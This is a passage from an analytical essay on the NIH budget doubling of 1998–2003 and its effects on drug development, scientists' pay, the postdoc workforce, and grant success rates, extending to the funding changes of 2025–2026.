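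The 40% came from the Trump administration's proposed cut, but a cut of that size would also have almost exactly undone the doubling, which raised the NIH's purchasing power by 66%. The study therefore comes closer than most to testing whether the lower-ranked grants that a larger budget makes possible contribute anything to medicine.

A drug can count towards the 51.4% without having depended on the lower-ranked grants, so the figure is not the share of drugs that would not exist without them. Suppose a drug's patents cite five NIH-funded papers, and two-fifths of all such papers come from lower-ranked grants. The chance that at least one of the five does is 92%, even if the company needed none of them. The 11.7% figure is a better guide to how heavily drugs drew on this research, although it does not prove dependence either. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* reports that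 the team found no evidence that work linked to the lower-ranked grants was of lower quality. This result is more relevant to the doubling, and it counts against the idea that NIH had run out of good projects. But the study removes grants from every year between 1980 and 2007, so it does not test the effect of a sudden increase.

Drugs are also an incomplete measure of health. Sampat notes that the study leaves out biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, and any advance that doesn't involve a patent. He also describes a 2012 study by Blume-Kohout that followed 67 disease categories from 1975 to 2006. More drugs later entered early human trials for diseases with more NIH funding, but there was no robust effect on the large late-stage trials that come before approval. More research does not reliably lead to more treatments, at least within the period that economists can observe.

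### Did the money go into salaries?

A surge of money can also go into higher pay for existing scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most R&D spending goes to salaries, and that the supply of R&D workers responds little to pay. Sattari and colleagues later found that biomedical laboratories similarly spend about three-quarters of any additional money on employees.

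Using American wage data from 1968 to 1994, Goolsbee found that federal R&D spending significantly raised scientists' pay, above all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. According to Postrel's *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining and civil engineers, who seldom did defence work, got no such rise. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the benefits of government R&D may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government money also have to pay the higher salaries, so they can afford less research.

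Azoulay and colleagues' patent estimate would miss most of this because they compared research areas with one another. A rise in pay across biomedicine would affect every area, whether or not it happened to get more funding.

The effect was probably smaller during the doubling than in Goolsbee's data. The budget grew 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and 66% after adjusting for the biomedical price index. Even if the surge caused that entire gap, higher prices absorbed only about an eighth of the real increase, and laboratory costs also rose faster than other prices in years when the budget grew more slowly. Recruitment from abroad probably helped to hold pay down. But the biomedical index tracks what laboratories pay for staff, so it would not reflect a decline in the ability of people hired in a hurry, or the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Higher pay is also not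 simply a waste, since Freeman and Van Reenen expect it to draw more talented people into science in the long run.

### How far "the doubling failed" is justified

Freeman and Van Reenen think the steady paper counts are consistent with the idea that a gradual increase would have achieved more. The counts are also consistent with ordinary diminishing returns. If each additional laboratory adds a little less than the one before, output will lag behind spending whether the budget doubles in five years or in twenty. Measuring the effect of speed would require comparing fields or institutes that received similar increases over different lengths of time. In Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen concede that it is difficult to tell whether slower growth would have produced more, so their case for it still depends mainly on the theory of adjustment costs.

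The doubling probably produced a good deal of additional research, but at a higher price per paper than before. NIH grants lead to more papers and probably to more private patents, and the lower-ranked grants appear in the patents of many approved drugs, so the extra money does not appear to have been wasted. The doubling did fail if the goal was twice the discoveries for twice the money. Nothing in the publication record shows such a gain, and studies of individual grants suggest that it was never realistic. It is unknown how much of the higher price came from the budget growing too fast and how much would have come with growth at any speed.

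## What happened to the people trained during the surge?

Biomedical laboratories spend most of any extra money on employees, so the doubling mainly paid for more staff, many of them students and postdocs. A postdoc costs about a quarter less than a permanent staff scientist, according to The Transmitter's *Static pay, shrinking prospects fuel neuroscience postdoc decline*. Temporary employees are also safer to hire because grants run out after a few years.

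Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) report in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* that research grants paid for 65% of American postdocs in 2010, while fellowships and training programmes paid for 18%. A funder can set the number of fellowships with future jobs in mind, but the number of postdocs on research grants depends on how much laboratory work there is to do, and universities decide separately how many professors to hire.

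### Researchers from abroad came first

A doctorate in biology often takes six years or more, so laboratories at first recruited many of the extra researchers from abroad. In 1994 the United States had about as many postdocs on temporary visas as American ones, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom. From 1999 visa holders outnumbered Americans, whose number stayed flat for several years. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that about half of the foreign-born postdocs had earned their doctorates outside the country.

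By one count, the number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% during the doubling, and full-time senior faculty in the life sciences by 13%. That gap is smaller than talk of a glut would suggest, because universities were hiring too. But most of the students who enrolled during the surge were still working on their doctorates in 2003, so these figures leave them out.

### Students followed the market they could see

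A doctorate takes so long that today's salaries are a poor guide to whether it is worth starting. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) tested whether students looked ahead or went by current conditions. Economists call the latter "cobweb" expectations, after a diagram of farm prices. When a crop is expensive, farmers plant a lot of it, harvest at the same time and sell into a glut.

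Blume-Kohout and Clack used federal surveys to assemble yearly figures for 1999 to 2010 on the pay and employment of biomedical scientists, what biology and chemistry graduates earned in other work, how many students began graduate programmes, and how many students NIH supported. Pay affects enrolment, but enrolment eventually also affects pay. To separate these effects, Blume-Kohout and Clack used only changes in pay that they could predict from drug companies' research spending three and four years earlier. That spending raises demand for biologists but pays for few students directly.

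A 1% rise in scientists' pay, relative to pay in alternative careers, was associated with about 3.4% more enrolment the same year. Pay and job growth six years later, when those students would be looking for work, had no detectable connection with enrolment. NIH support was also directly associated with enrolment, with about one additional entrant for each additional student NIH supported.

These results rest on only eight years of data. The 95% range for the 3.4% figure runs from just above zero to about 6.6%. The method may also have missed some foresight among students, because drug company spending only weakly predicted pay six years ahead. Enrolment could partly drive the number of funded places, since an unusually large class gives laboratories more students to put on grants. But newer work that Ginther and Rosenbloom cite has a similar result, with a 10% increase in public support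 for graduate training raising the number of doctorates by 8 to 9%.

Blume-Kohout and Clack also found that when the share of students with NIH support rose by 1%, the share of that year's entrants who finished within six years fell by nearly 2%. They suggest that universities with more money admitted weaker candidates, who were more likely to drop out. Some students may have left with a master's degree because jobs were plentiful. Others may have stayed longer because their laboratories could keep paying them. This would explain why more funding in the fifth and sixth years also went with fewer completions, while more funding in the third and fourth years went with more.

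This estimate is hard to take literally. If enrolment rises by less than 1% and completion falls by nearly 2%, extra funding should reduce the number of doctorates, but the number rose by about 40%. The estimate uses five years of data, and the average biomedical doctorate took 7.5 years in 1998, so many of the students who appeared not to finish probably finished later.

The extra graduates arrived on the schedule one would expect from the length of the training. American universities awarded about 8,500 life science doctorates a year from 1998 to 2004, according to Ginther and Rosenbloom. The number started to rise in 2005, just after NIH's budget stopped growing, and reached about 12,000 in 2012. Over the same period, the share of graduates with no definite job or postdoc rose from 27.6% to 37%. Among those who did have definite plans, the share going to a postdoc rose from 60.9% in 1998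 to a peak of 70% in 2010. If that share still held in 2012, the numbers were roughly as follows:

| Plans at graduation | 1998 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| A postdoc | 3,750 | 5,300 |
| Another job | 2,400 | 2,250 |
| Nothing definite | 2,350 | 4,450 |
| All life science doctorates | 8,500 | 12,000 |

There were 3,500 more graduates a year, but no more of them were going straight into ordinary jobs. The additional people either took postdocs or graduated without a definite plan. (Having no plan at graduation is different from being unemployed a year later, and Blume-Kohout and Clack note that new life science doctorates had relatively high rates of employment.)

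### Postdocs stayed longer

In *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015) studied people who already had doctorates. They used a federal survey from 1995, 2001 and 2003 that included about 3,700 postdocs. To isolate the effect of the doubling, they measured how biomedical postdocs changed between 1995 and the two later surveys, then subtracted the change among postdocs in other fields.

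| Postdocs | Time in current postdoc | Papers in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months longer | No clear change |
| US citizens | 8 months longer | No clear change |
| Green-card holders | No clear change | 44% more |
| Temporary visa holders | 6 months shorter (weak evidence) | No clear change |

Hur and colleagues see the postdoc partly as a way to wait for a faculty job. When money is plentiful, postdocs can wait longer, and principal investigators can keep workers they have already trained. Citizens can stay on without a visa limit, while people on a common work visa have only six years. The jump in papers among green-card holders is striking, but it needs confirming because it comes from 492 people and is one of several comparisons.

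Publications showed no clear change, but a sizeable improvement could have gone unnoticed. The best estimate for all postdocs was a rise of about 9%, with a 95% range from a 3% fall to a 23% rise. The survey also asked about the previous five years, so people who answered in 2001 counted papers from as early as 1996, before the surge.

The evidence for longer postdoc stays is also open to question. In the raw averages, stays lengthened by about four months in biomedicine and shortened by about two in other fields. If the technology boom of the late 1990s drew physicists and engineers out of postdocs early, this comparison exaggerates the effect of the doubling. Agres's *Best and worst of times for biomedical scientists*, a news report from around that time, described postdocs as becoming rarer and shorter among American biomedical scientists.

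The survey covers only people with American doctorates, so it leaves out many of the foreign researchers who took the new posts. In 2017 it counted 18,400 postdocs at American academic institutions, while a count based on the universities' own reports found more than 64,000. Hur and colleagues' results don't show whether the researchers who trained abroad published more or less than those they joined.

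### How much of the surplus came from the doubling?

There were already too many postdocs for the available faculty posts when the doubling began. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdocs per tenured life scientist at American universities rose by more than 40%, from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, the first year of large increases. They report that during the doubling the number of postdocs grew by 18% and senior faculty by 13%, which would have raised the ratio only to about 0.80. In a 1998 report, the National Research Council warned that universities were producing more life science PhDs than there were jobs in which they could use their training independently.

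The number of postdocs also kept rising long after NIH's budget stopped growing. Garrison, Justement and Gerbi (2016), in *Biomedical science postdocs*, found that the number in biology and medicine rose every year from 1979 to 2010, then fell by 5.5% in three years. If the doubling were the main cause of the growth, the growth should have been much slower before 1998 and stopped soon after the extra graduates arrived.

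Other changes made faculty jobs scarcer. In 1994 American universities lost the power to make professors retire at a set age. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite a simulation in which this led universities to hire roughly 20% fewer younger scientists into tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent job. The recession that began in late 2007 led more professors to put off retirement and encouraged people to stay in education.

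The recession does not explain the rise in doctorates, though. Someone who went to graduate school to escape it would have finished around 2015, and the rise began in 2005. That timing fits students who enrolled during the doubling much better, so the doubling probably produced most of that wave of graduates. They entered a job market that had been declining for decades and was about to get much worse.

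### Industry as an outlet

Levitt (2010), in *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows*, traced 417 of the 439 people who began a prestigious NIH fellowship between 1992 and 1994. By 2009, more of them worked in industry than had tenure at a research university.

| Most recent position | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Industry | 30% |
| Tenured at a research university | 27% |
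| Research post without independence | 20% |
| No scientific papers after 1999 | 14% |
| Other college post | 6% |
| Group leader at a research institute | 4% |

Levitt counts fellows with no papers after 1999 as having left science. By that measure most stayed, although 22% of the women had left, compared with 9% of the men. Industry had plenty of money to hire fellows. The combined yearly research budget of drug, biotechnology and medical device companies rose from $21 billion in 1994 to $60.9 billion in 2008. NIH's budget rose by less than half as much over the same period, from $10.4 billion to $27.9 billion.

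But these fellows had finished their doctorates before the doubling, so they looked for permanent jobs while both universities and companies were expanding. The number of medical school faculty with PhDs rose by 48% from 1993 to 2004. Even with that advantage, only 27% of the fellows got tenure at a research university. In an earlier NIH study of fellows who started between 1975 and 1992, 46% had reached a comparable rank twelve years after their doctorates. The two studies found people differently, so the gap is approximate, but it is more evidence that academic careers were getting harder to enter before the surge.

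People who trained during the surge finished at a worse time. Medical school hiring stopped growing after 2004, and by 2010 drug companies were laying off staff. Blume-Kohout and Clack report that from 2006 the yearly output of biomedical doctorates generally exceeded the growth in related jobs, including jobs in industry. They estimate, from seven years of data, that a 10% increase in the number of biomedical scientists lowered their relative pay by about 7.5%. Industry could absorb a surplus only by paying people less or hiring them for work that did not need a doctorate, and many graduates reported taking jobs outside research.

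Whether there was a surplus of researchers depends on which jobs one counts. There had been far too many candidates for academic posts for years, and after about 2006 there were probably too many for research jobs of any kind. But there is little sign of mass unemployment.

### Is leaving academia a loss?

Many trainees did not want to become professors. In a study that Blume-Kohout and Clack cite, 39% of life science students early in their doctorates rated a research professorship as extremely attractive, and 33% did so near the end. Not everyone who left academia should therefore be counted as harmed by the surge. The public also keeps much of the benefit of the training it paid for when a company hires the trainee, particularly if that person goes on to develop drugs.

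Hur and colleagues report that most postdocs wanted tenure-track jobs and only 21% got them. In one of the studies that Ginther and Rosenbloom review, Ginther and Shulamit Kahn compared postdocs with biomedical graduates who had skipped the postdoc. The postdocs had been the more productive students, yet they earned substantially less in later jobs. People who end up in industry lose money mainly because they spend years on low pay before getting there. By paying for longer postdocs, the doubling could have increased that loss, even while it gave people a better chance to keep trying for a tenure-track job.

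Gerry Rubin, a geneticist who went from a two-year postdoc to a Harvard faculty job in 1976, told The Transmitter that his five most recent doctoral students all went straight into industry. He said he thinks they are "wealthier and happier" than his postdocs who became professors.

### Careers since 2010

Trainees did eventually respond to poor prospects. Applications for NIH's main postdoctoral fellowship fell from 2,284 in 2012 to 1,438 in 2022, according to The Transmitter. Ginther and Rosenbloom found that the annual number of R01 grants rose by 31% from 2017, while the number of biomedical postdocs fell by 7%. During the doubling, more grants had brought more postdocs. This time laboratories added graduate students, perhaps because fewer people with doctorates wanted the job or because students were cheaper. More grants don't always bring more postdocs, so a future surge in NIH funding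 need not produce the same glut.

The number of American postdocs reached 69,877 in 2024, the highest on record, according to *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*, a report from NCSES, the government's science statistics agency. That was above the 2019 level, which Ginther and Rosenbloom suggested in 2025 might have been a permanent peak. But the biological and biomedical sciences had only 20,234 postdocs in 2024, down from 21,781 in 2017, according to NCSES's *Distribution of postdoctoral appointees across science, engineering, and health fields*. In health fields, the number of university researchers who were neither faculty nor postdocs also grew, from 7,528 in 2020 to 10,140 in 2024, according to NCSES. Such posts usually pay better than a postdoc and offer more security, but they rarely lead to running one's own laboratory.

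The job market for new graduates has not recovered. NCSES reports that in 2024 only 63% of new doctorate recipients in the biological and biomedical sciences had a definite job or postdoc, the lowest share of any science field and the same as for life scientists in 2012. Among American citizens and permanent residents with definite plans in the United States, 63% were going to a postdoc, 18% to industry and 12% to an academic job, based on figures in NCSES's *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. According to *Becoming Biomedical Faculty* (2026), only 15% of biomedical graduates get a tenure-track post of any kind within six years.

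The funding disruptions of 2025 gave young scientists a new reason to leave. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories in March 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026). Respondents were recalling their earlier views after the disruptions had begun, which may exaggerate the change, and Sadun cautions that people do not always act on their intentions. If students judge a career by current conditions, as Blume-Kohout and Clack found, some will have turned away from biology because of cuts that Congress later rejected. Universities would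 not see the resulting shortage of graduates until the early 2030s.

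## Why did grants become harder to win after the budget doubled?

NIH funded 24% of applications for R01 grants on new projects in 2003 but only 16% in 2006, although its budget had grown by more than $1 billion. Few of the students who enrolled during the surge were ready to apply by 2006. More than three-quarters of the extra applications for R01s and equivalent grants came from scientists who had held NIH grants before, according to figures in Freeman and Van Reenen. Many of these scientists worked at universities that had hired staff and built facilities because they expected the budget to keep growing.

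### Universities planned for more growth

Even before the doubling, NIH's budget grew by about 9% a year from 1970 to 1998, unadjusted for inflation, a rate at which it doubles every eight years. Bourne (2013), a pharmacologist whose own work NIH supported for almost 40 years, argues in *The writing on the wall* that biomedical research was "addicted to expansion" well before the doubling raised growth to 15% a year. In his account, universities competed by hiring more investigators, building more laboratories, shifting salaries onto grants and taking on more trainees. This produced more grant applicants, which made the competition fiercer and gave universities a reason to expand again.

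The doubling sped this up. *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations* (Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2012) quotes a 2007 report in Science that institutions everywhere were putting up research buildings and hiring faculty to fill them, expecting to recover the cost from the grants those faculty would win. Zerhouni estimated that institutions put $15 billion into new facilities between 1998 and 2007. A university that has borrowed to build a laboratory owes the payments whether or not its scientists win grants, so it has a strong reason to press them to apply.

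Federal accounting rules also favored buildings over salaries. NIH pays universities for overhead, such as buildings and administration, on top of a project's direct costs. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, puts the total at about $1.50 for each dollar of direct costs. If a grant pays a professor's $150,000 salary, NIH sends the university that amount plus roughly $75,000 in overhead. If the university pays the salary itself, it gets no overhead for it, because the salary doesn't count as a direct cost. But universities can reclaim some of the cost of building laboratories. Overhead payments aren't pure profit, since they cover real expenses, but Bourne concluded that under these rules an institution would be crazy not to put scarce money into buildings rather than people.

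He wanted NIH to pay no more than 90% of any investigator's salary from research grants, and to lower that limit by ten percentage points every five years until it reached 50%. He thought even a hint of such a change would terrify medical schools, so he proposed spreading it over two decades.

In most professions, poor prospects eventually discourage people from joining. Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer, argued in *Structural disequilibria in biomedical research* (2008) that this effect was much weaker in American biomedicine. When budgets rose, laboratories could recruit students and postdocs from countries with fewer opportunities, as they did during the doubling. Gomez Diaz and colleagues add that foreign recruits can replace Americans who give up, so worse prospects need not shrink the workforce.

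Expanding made sense for a single university, which could hope for a larger share of NIH's money if it added 20 laboratories. But when every university expands at the same rate, no university's share grows and everyone's success rate falls. Bourne suspected that universities kept quiet about the problem because each expected its weaker competitors to fail first.

The plateau also hurt NIH's own laboratories, although their scientists do not depend on R01 grants. NIH was the largest single employer of biomedical researchers, with more than 1,000 principal investigators. Freeman and Van Reenen report that tighter budgets reduced that number by 9%, or roughly 100 people. A researcher at the child health institute, which was hit especially hard, called the situation "a completely new category of nightmare". A flat budget could therefore close laboratories even without a surge in applications.

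### How far the odds fell

Freeman and Van Reenen compiled NIH's figures for R01 grants before, during and after the change. For new projects they were:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Success rate at first attempt | Attempts per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 2.0 |
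| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | 8.4% | 2.1 |

For renewals of existing grants they were:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 5,510 | 2,624 | 47.6% |
| 2003 | 5,785 | 2,858 | 49.4% |
| 2006 | 6,830 | 2,388 | 35.0% |
| 2007 | 6,586 | 2,468 | 37.5% |

The doubling barely changed the success rate for new projects, because applications grew by 26% and awards by 30%. More scientists were applying, and their grants were larger. After 2003, applications kept rising while awards fell by a fifth.

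The chance of success fell most for first submissions. In 2003 about half of the scientists who won a grant for a new project did so with their original proposal. By 2007 only 28% did, and the others had to revise their proposals in response to reviewers and resubmit them. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that these resubmissions delayed projects by perhaps a year.

A scientist seeking to renew a grant had roughly an even chance in 2003 and about a one-in-three chance in 2006. A laboratory that loses a renewal may have to dismiss people it has already trained. Success rates fell slightly more for established scientists than for newcomers. Between 2003 and 2006 the rate fell by a third for previously funded applicants, from 35.1% to 23.6%, and by 28% for people seeking their first major grant, from 20.5% to 14.7%. NIH tried to protect newcomers in 2006 by cutting its payments on continuing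 grants by 2.35% and spending the savings on new researchers.

Grants had been nearly as hard to win a decade earlier. In 1993, when budget growth had slowed, NIH funded 15.6% of first-time applications and 27.4% of those from scientists with earlier grants. Grants can therefore become hard to win without a budget doubling. Success rates had recovered by 1998, but after 2003 they stayed low for two decades.

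### Why scarce grants attract more applications

If a prize becomes harder to win, one might expect fewer people to enter. Freeman and Van Reenen built a small model to explain why grant applications can rise instead. Each scientist wants one grant, which is worth V. An application costs c in time and effort and succeeds with probability p. The scientist can submit one application, two or none. Submitting one is worthwhile if

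pV > c

A second application makes a difference only if the first one fails and the second succeeds. The chance of that is p(1 − p), so the second is worth submitting if

p(1 − p)V > c

Suppose a grant is worth ten times the cost of applying. Scientists with less than a 10% chance stay out. Those with a chance between about 11% and 89% submit two applications. Those above 89% submit only one, since they are unlikely to need a second.

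Suppose NIH makes fewer awards and everyone's chances drop. A strong applicant whose chance falls from 95% to 70% starts submitting two applications, while a weaker one whose chance falls from 12% to 8% gives up. The total number of applications can rise or fall, depending on how many scientists respond in each way. Freeman and Van Reenen think that after 2003 many scientists who had been able to count on winning no longer could, and began to submit extra proposals.

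Soft money strengthens the effect because it makes a grant more valuable to the applicant. A professor with a secure salary loses a project when an application fails, while one whose salary depends on grants may also lose the job. If a grant is worth 20 times the effort of applying, it makes sense to apply with only a 5% chance of success, so researchers on soft money keep applying at success rates that would deter others.

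In the model, scientists submit both applications at the same time, but many real second attempts were revised versions of a proposal that NIH had already turned down. When NIH cuts awards, extra resubmissions of this kind lower the success rate only slightly further. If 600 scientists a year need a grant, everyone who fails tries once more, and NIH makes 250 awards, it receives about 1,060 applications a year and funds 23.6% of them. If it cuts awards to 200, more people need their second try, but applications rise by only 3%. The success rate falls to 18.3%, compared with 18.9% if there had been no additional resubmissions.

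NIH's actual figures look similar. In an appendix, Freeman and Van Reenen count applications and applicants for R01s and equivalent grants. In 2003, 20,027 applicants submitted an average of 1.23 applications each. In 2006, 22,946 applicants submitted an average of 1.27. The number of applicants rose by 15% and applications per person by 3%, so repeat applications within a year explain only about a fifth of the growth in applications. Repeat applications matter more over longer periods, because a scientist who fails one year and tries again the next is counted in both years.

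The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of academic science, saw the same behavior without NIH's boom and bust. Its budget grew more modestly. In 2001 White House budget officials worried that NSF's researchers were spending too much time on proposals, so the agency decided to make larger awards and hold down their number. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, the results were as follows:

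| NSF | 1997 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 19,935 | 31,514 |
| Awards | 5,961 | 6,708 |
| Success rate | 30% | 21% |
| Average award | $78,223 | $134,595 |
| Proposals per successful scientist | 1.7 | 2.2 |

NSF wanted scientists to write fewer proposals, but they wrote more. A new system that made submission easier may have caused part of the increase. Over the same nine years, NIH's success rate for new R01 projects fell from 23.5% to 16.3%, almost the same proportional drop as NSF's, which suggests that the doubling was not the only cause of NIH's trouble. Success rates fall whenever demand for grants grows faster than the number of grants, and they fall faster if the agency also makes its grants larger.

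Scientists have to review the extra applications as well as write them. Robert Siliciano, an infectious disease researcher at Johns Hopkins, told a Senate panel in 2007 that the share of his time spent on applications had risen from about 30% to about 60%. He was arguing for more money, and one scientist's estimate is weak evidence about the average. But both NIH and NSF reported that their review systems were overloaded. Bourne adds that review becomes more arbitrary when there is money for only the top few proposals, since one ranked in the top 20% is often as good as one in the top 10%. If luck matters more, rejected applicants have even more reason to reapply.

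### Which cause mattered most?

The success rate for new R01 projects fell by eight percentage points between 2003 and 2006. The drop in awards contributed slightly more to this decline than the rise in applications. If NIH had kept making 4,526 awards and only applications had grown, the rate would have been 20.4%. If awards had fallen but applications had stayed the same, it would have been 19.3%.

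NIH made fewer new awards, even though its budget had not fallen, mainly because most of the money was going to grants it had made in the previous few years. Some was also going to the large team projects that, as Berg recalls, many institutes had started halfway through the doubling. The total number of research grants NIH was paying for, including those already under way, rose from 46,081 in 2003 to 46,797 in 2006, and its spending on them rose by 9%.

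Larger grants reduced the number of awards mostly earlier, during the doubling itself. From 1998 to 2003, NIH's spending on research grants rose by 88%. The number of grants rose by 37% and their average size by 38%, while laboratory prices rose by about 20%. If the average grant had grown only as fast as those prices, the same money would have paid for about 53,000 grants in 2003, some 7,000 more than NIH funded. According to Gomez Diaz and colleagues, NIH deliberately made grants larger to avoid making more awards than it could sustain. That was a reasonable precaution, since the additional grants would have meant thousands more scientists seeking renewals when the money stopped growing.

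Growth in the size of grants explains little of why they became harder to win after 2003. The average new R01 grew by 4% in three years, well below inflation, although Freeman and Van Reenen write that NIH maintained the grants' real value. NIH responded to inflation partly by raising grants to cover scientists' rising costs, which left money for fewer awards, and partly by letting each grant buy less research.

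Over a longer period, the growth in the number of scientists matters most. Wahls reports that about 60,000 different people applied for NIH project grants in the five years to 2003, and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015. The number who won at least one grant stayed at about 27,500, so an applicant's chance of winning fell from about 46% to 31%. The increase in applicants accounts for the whole decline, though NIH's shrinking purchasing power helps explain why it could not support more winners.

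That increase probably kept success rates low long after the grants from the surge had expired. Berg's figures show that applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended, which fits Zerhouni's point that many new laboratories opened too late for the surge.

It is harder to say how many of the 30,000 extra applicants the doubling created. Gomez Diaz and colleagues tried to find out by simulating the biomedical workforce from 1970 to 2012. Their model included young and established researchers, the grants they sought, the time they spent applying and the pressure from their universities. They adjusted the model until its results resembled the historical record, then ran it again without the doubling.

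In that second run, success rates were considerably higher for most of the period after 1998. Total hours of research hardly changed despite the lower budget, because researchers spent less time writing applications. The simulated budget grew by about 8% a year and overtook the actual budget shortly after 2009. That budget result depends heavily on the assumption that Congress has limited goodwill towards NIH, which the doubling used up. This is plausible, but nobody can measure that goodwill. The original simulation also shows applications jumping early in the doubling, but they actually grew modestly at first and steeply later. Hours of research are also a poor measure of discoveries, particularly if the extra money bought better equipment.

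Gomez Diaz and colleagues also tested a doubling in which each grant supported half as many students. Success rates after the surge were somewhat higher because fewer students went on to apply for grants. But total research fell, because students do so much of the work. A funder that wants extra research during a surge has to employ people to do it, and most of them will still want jobs when the surge ends.

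### Older first-time winners

The age at which scientists won their first major grant was rising long before the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen give the average age at a first R01 as 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. The share of R01 grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005.

They attribute this mainly to a change in how laboratories operate, not to the doubling. The change gave senior scientists an advantage in winning money and kept younger ones working for them as postdocs. The workforce as a whole was also ageing. Gomez Diaz and colleagues see a steeper rise in the age soon after 1998, and cite Teitelbaum's figure that early-career scientists fell from 23% of NIH grant winners in 1998 to 15% in 2005. The doubling may therefore have added to a trend that had already begun.

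Scientists who won their first standard R01 in 2025 were 44.1 years old on average, about one year older than in 2005, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026). The average had risen by more than five years over the two decades before 2005. If low success rates were the main reason for that rise, the average should have kept climbing while those rates stayed low. However, the average counts only winners, so it misses young scientists who gave up.

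Freeman and Van Reenen give three reasons why it matters whether young scientists win grants. Scientists may do their most original work when young. Students may also find science more attractive if they can expect to run a laboratory in their thirties. Finally, scientists learn from holding a grant, and younger ones have more years to use what they learn. A funder choosing between two equally good proposals should therefore prefer the younger applicant. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody had tested whether young scientists achieve less in someone else's laboratory than in their own, and that older scientists might pass on what they learn to students more quickly. But they note that NIH had a great deal of new money between 1998 and 2003 and did not use it to improve the prospects of students and postdocs.

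### A second squeeze, in 2025

In 2025 grants again became much harder to win, this time with no plateau to blame. The figures come from NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) and cover all research project grants, of which R01s are the largest group:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 51,883 | 55,418 | 62,592 |
| New and renewed grants | 11,052 | 10,265 | 8,161 |
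| Success rate | 21.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Average size | $609,790 | $620,265 | $675,426 |
| Total spending on project grants | $25.4 billion | $25.7 billion | $26.5 billion |

NIH spent 3% more on project grants in 2025 than in 2024 but made 20.5% fewer new awards, partly because it paid for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year. According to NIH (2026), from June 2025 half of the remaining money for new and renewed project grants had to go to grants paid this way.

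Berg calculated that upfront grants took 16.2% of the money for new and renewed grants in 2024 and 30.1% in 2025. The number of R01s that NIH paid for more than a year ahead rose from 21 to 743. *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026), an analysis by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), counts only 367 in 2025 because it includes a grant only if the first payment covers the entire project. The change was abrupt by either count, and most of it came in the last three months of the budget year. Delays and cancelled grants had left NIH with billions of dollars to spend before the year ended, and paying for several years at once was a quick way to spend the money.

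Upfront payment explains only part of the drop. The success rate had already fallen by almost three percentage points in 2024. Berg estimates that the increase in upfront funding, if NIH kept it up, would reduce the number of new grants in 2026 by about 970. A similar reduction in 2025 would account for a little under half of the 2,104-award decline. His estimate assumes an equal mix of two-year and four-year grants, so it would be too low if more than half were four-year grants. The rise in applications also lowered the success rate considerably.

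NIH does not say why applications rose so much, but fear is a likely reason, since scientists had watched colleagues lose grants they had already won. The number of people applying for new R01-type grants rose by about 8%, while applications for such grants, including renewals, rose by 12%. This suggests that more people applied and many applied more often, much as Freeman and Van Reenen's model predicts when grants become less certain.

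Success rates fell for scientists at every career stage. According to NIH, the share of early-career applicants who won a new R01-type grant fell from 26.1% to 18.9%, and the share of established applicants fell from 27.3% to 19.6%. People seeking their first such grant more than ten years after finishing their training had the worst odds, and their rate fell from 15.8% to 10.0%.

NIH says it pays grants upfront for flexibility, because this leaves more of later budgets free. Berg accepts that this is partly true but thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Under the old system NIH renewed 98 to 99% of grants each year anyway, so upfront payment gives scientists little extra security. It also gives NIH fewer chances to check on their progress. Because the administration proposed the change together with a 40% budget cut, he suspects it wanted a pretext for supporting less research. He estimates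 that a budget increase of about 4% would have covered the extra upfront payments without any loss of new grants, and another 2.7% would have covered inflation.

Congress instead limited upfront payments in 2026 to their 2025 level, and the number of new grants recovered. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that new and renewed grants of all kinds fell by 19% in 2025, then returned to within 2% of their 2024 level in 2026. Upfront grants still made up 22% of new and renewed project grants, compared with 25% the year before. The recovery was stronger than Berg's forecast for project grants, although the forecast and AAMC's figures cover different sets of grants. Part of the recovery was to be expected, since NIH owed nothing more in 2026 on grants it had fully paid for in 2025. Early-career scientists did especially well. NIH (2026) announced that 1,648 of them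 won R01-type grants, the most on record and 44% more than in 2025. NIH had told its institutes to give these applicants priority, so a funder can protect newcomers when grants become harder to win.

The total number of grants continued to fall, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026, a drop of nearly 12% (Knott 2026, *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants*). This comparison slightly overstates the loss of research. NIH normally issues a separate award for each year of a grant, so a project it paid for in full in 2025 can still be running in 2026 without appearing in that year's total. But AAMC counts only about 1,000 more upfront project grants in 2025 than in 2024, so this explains only a small part of the drop.

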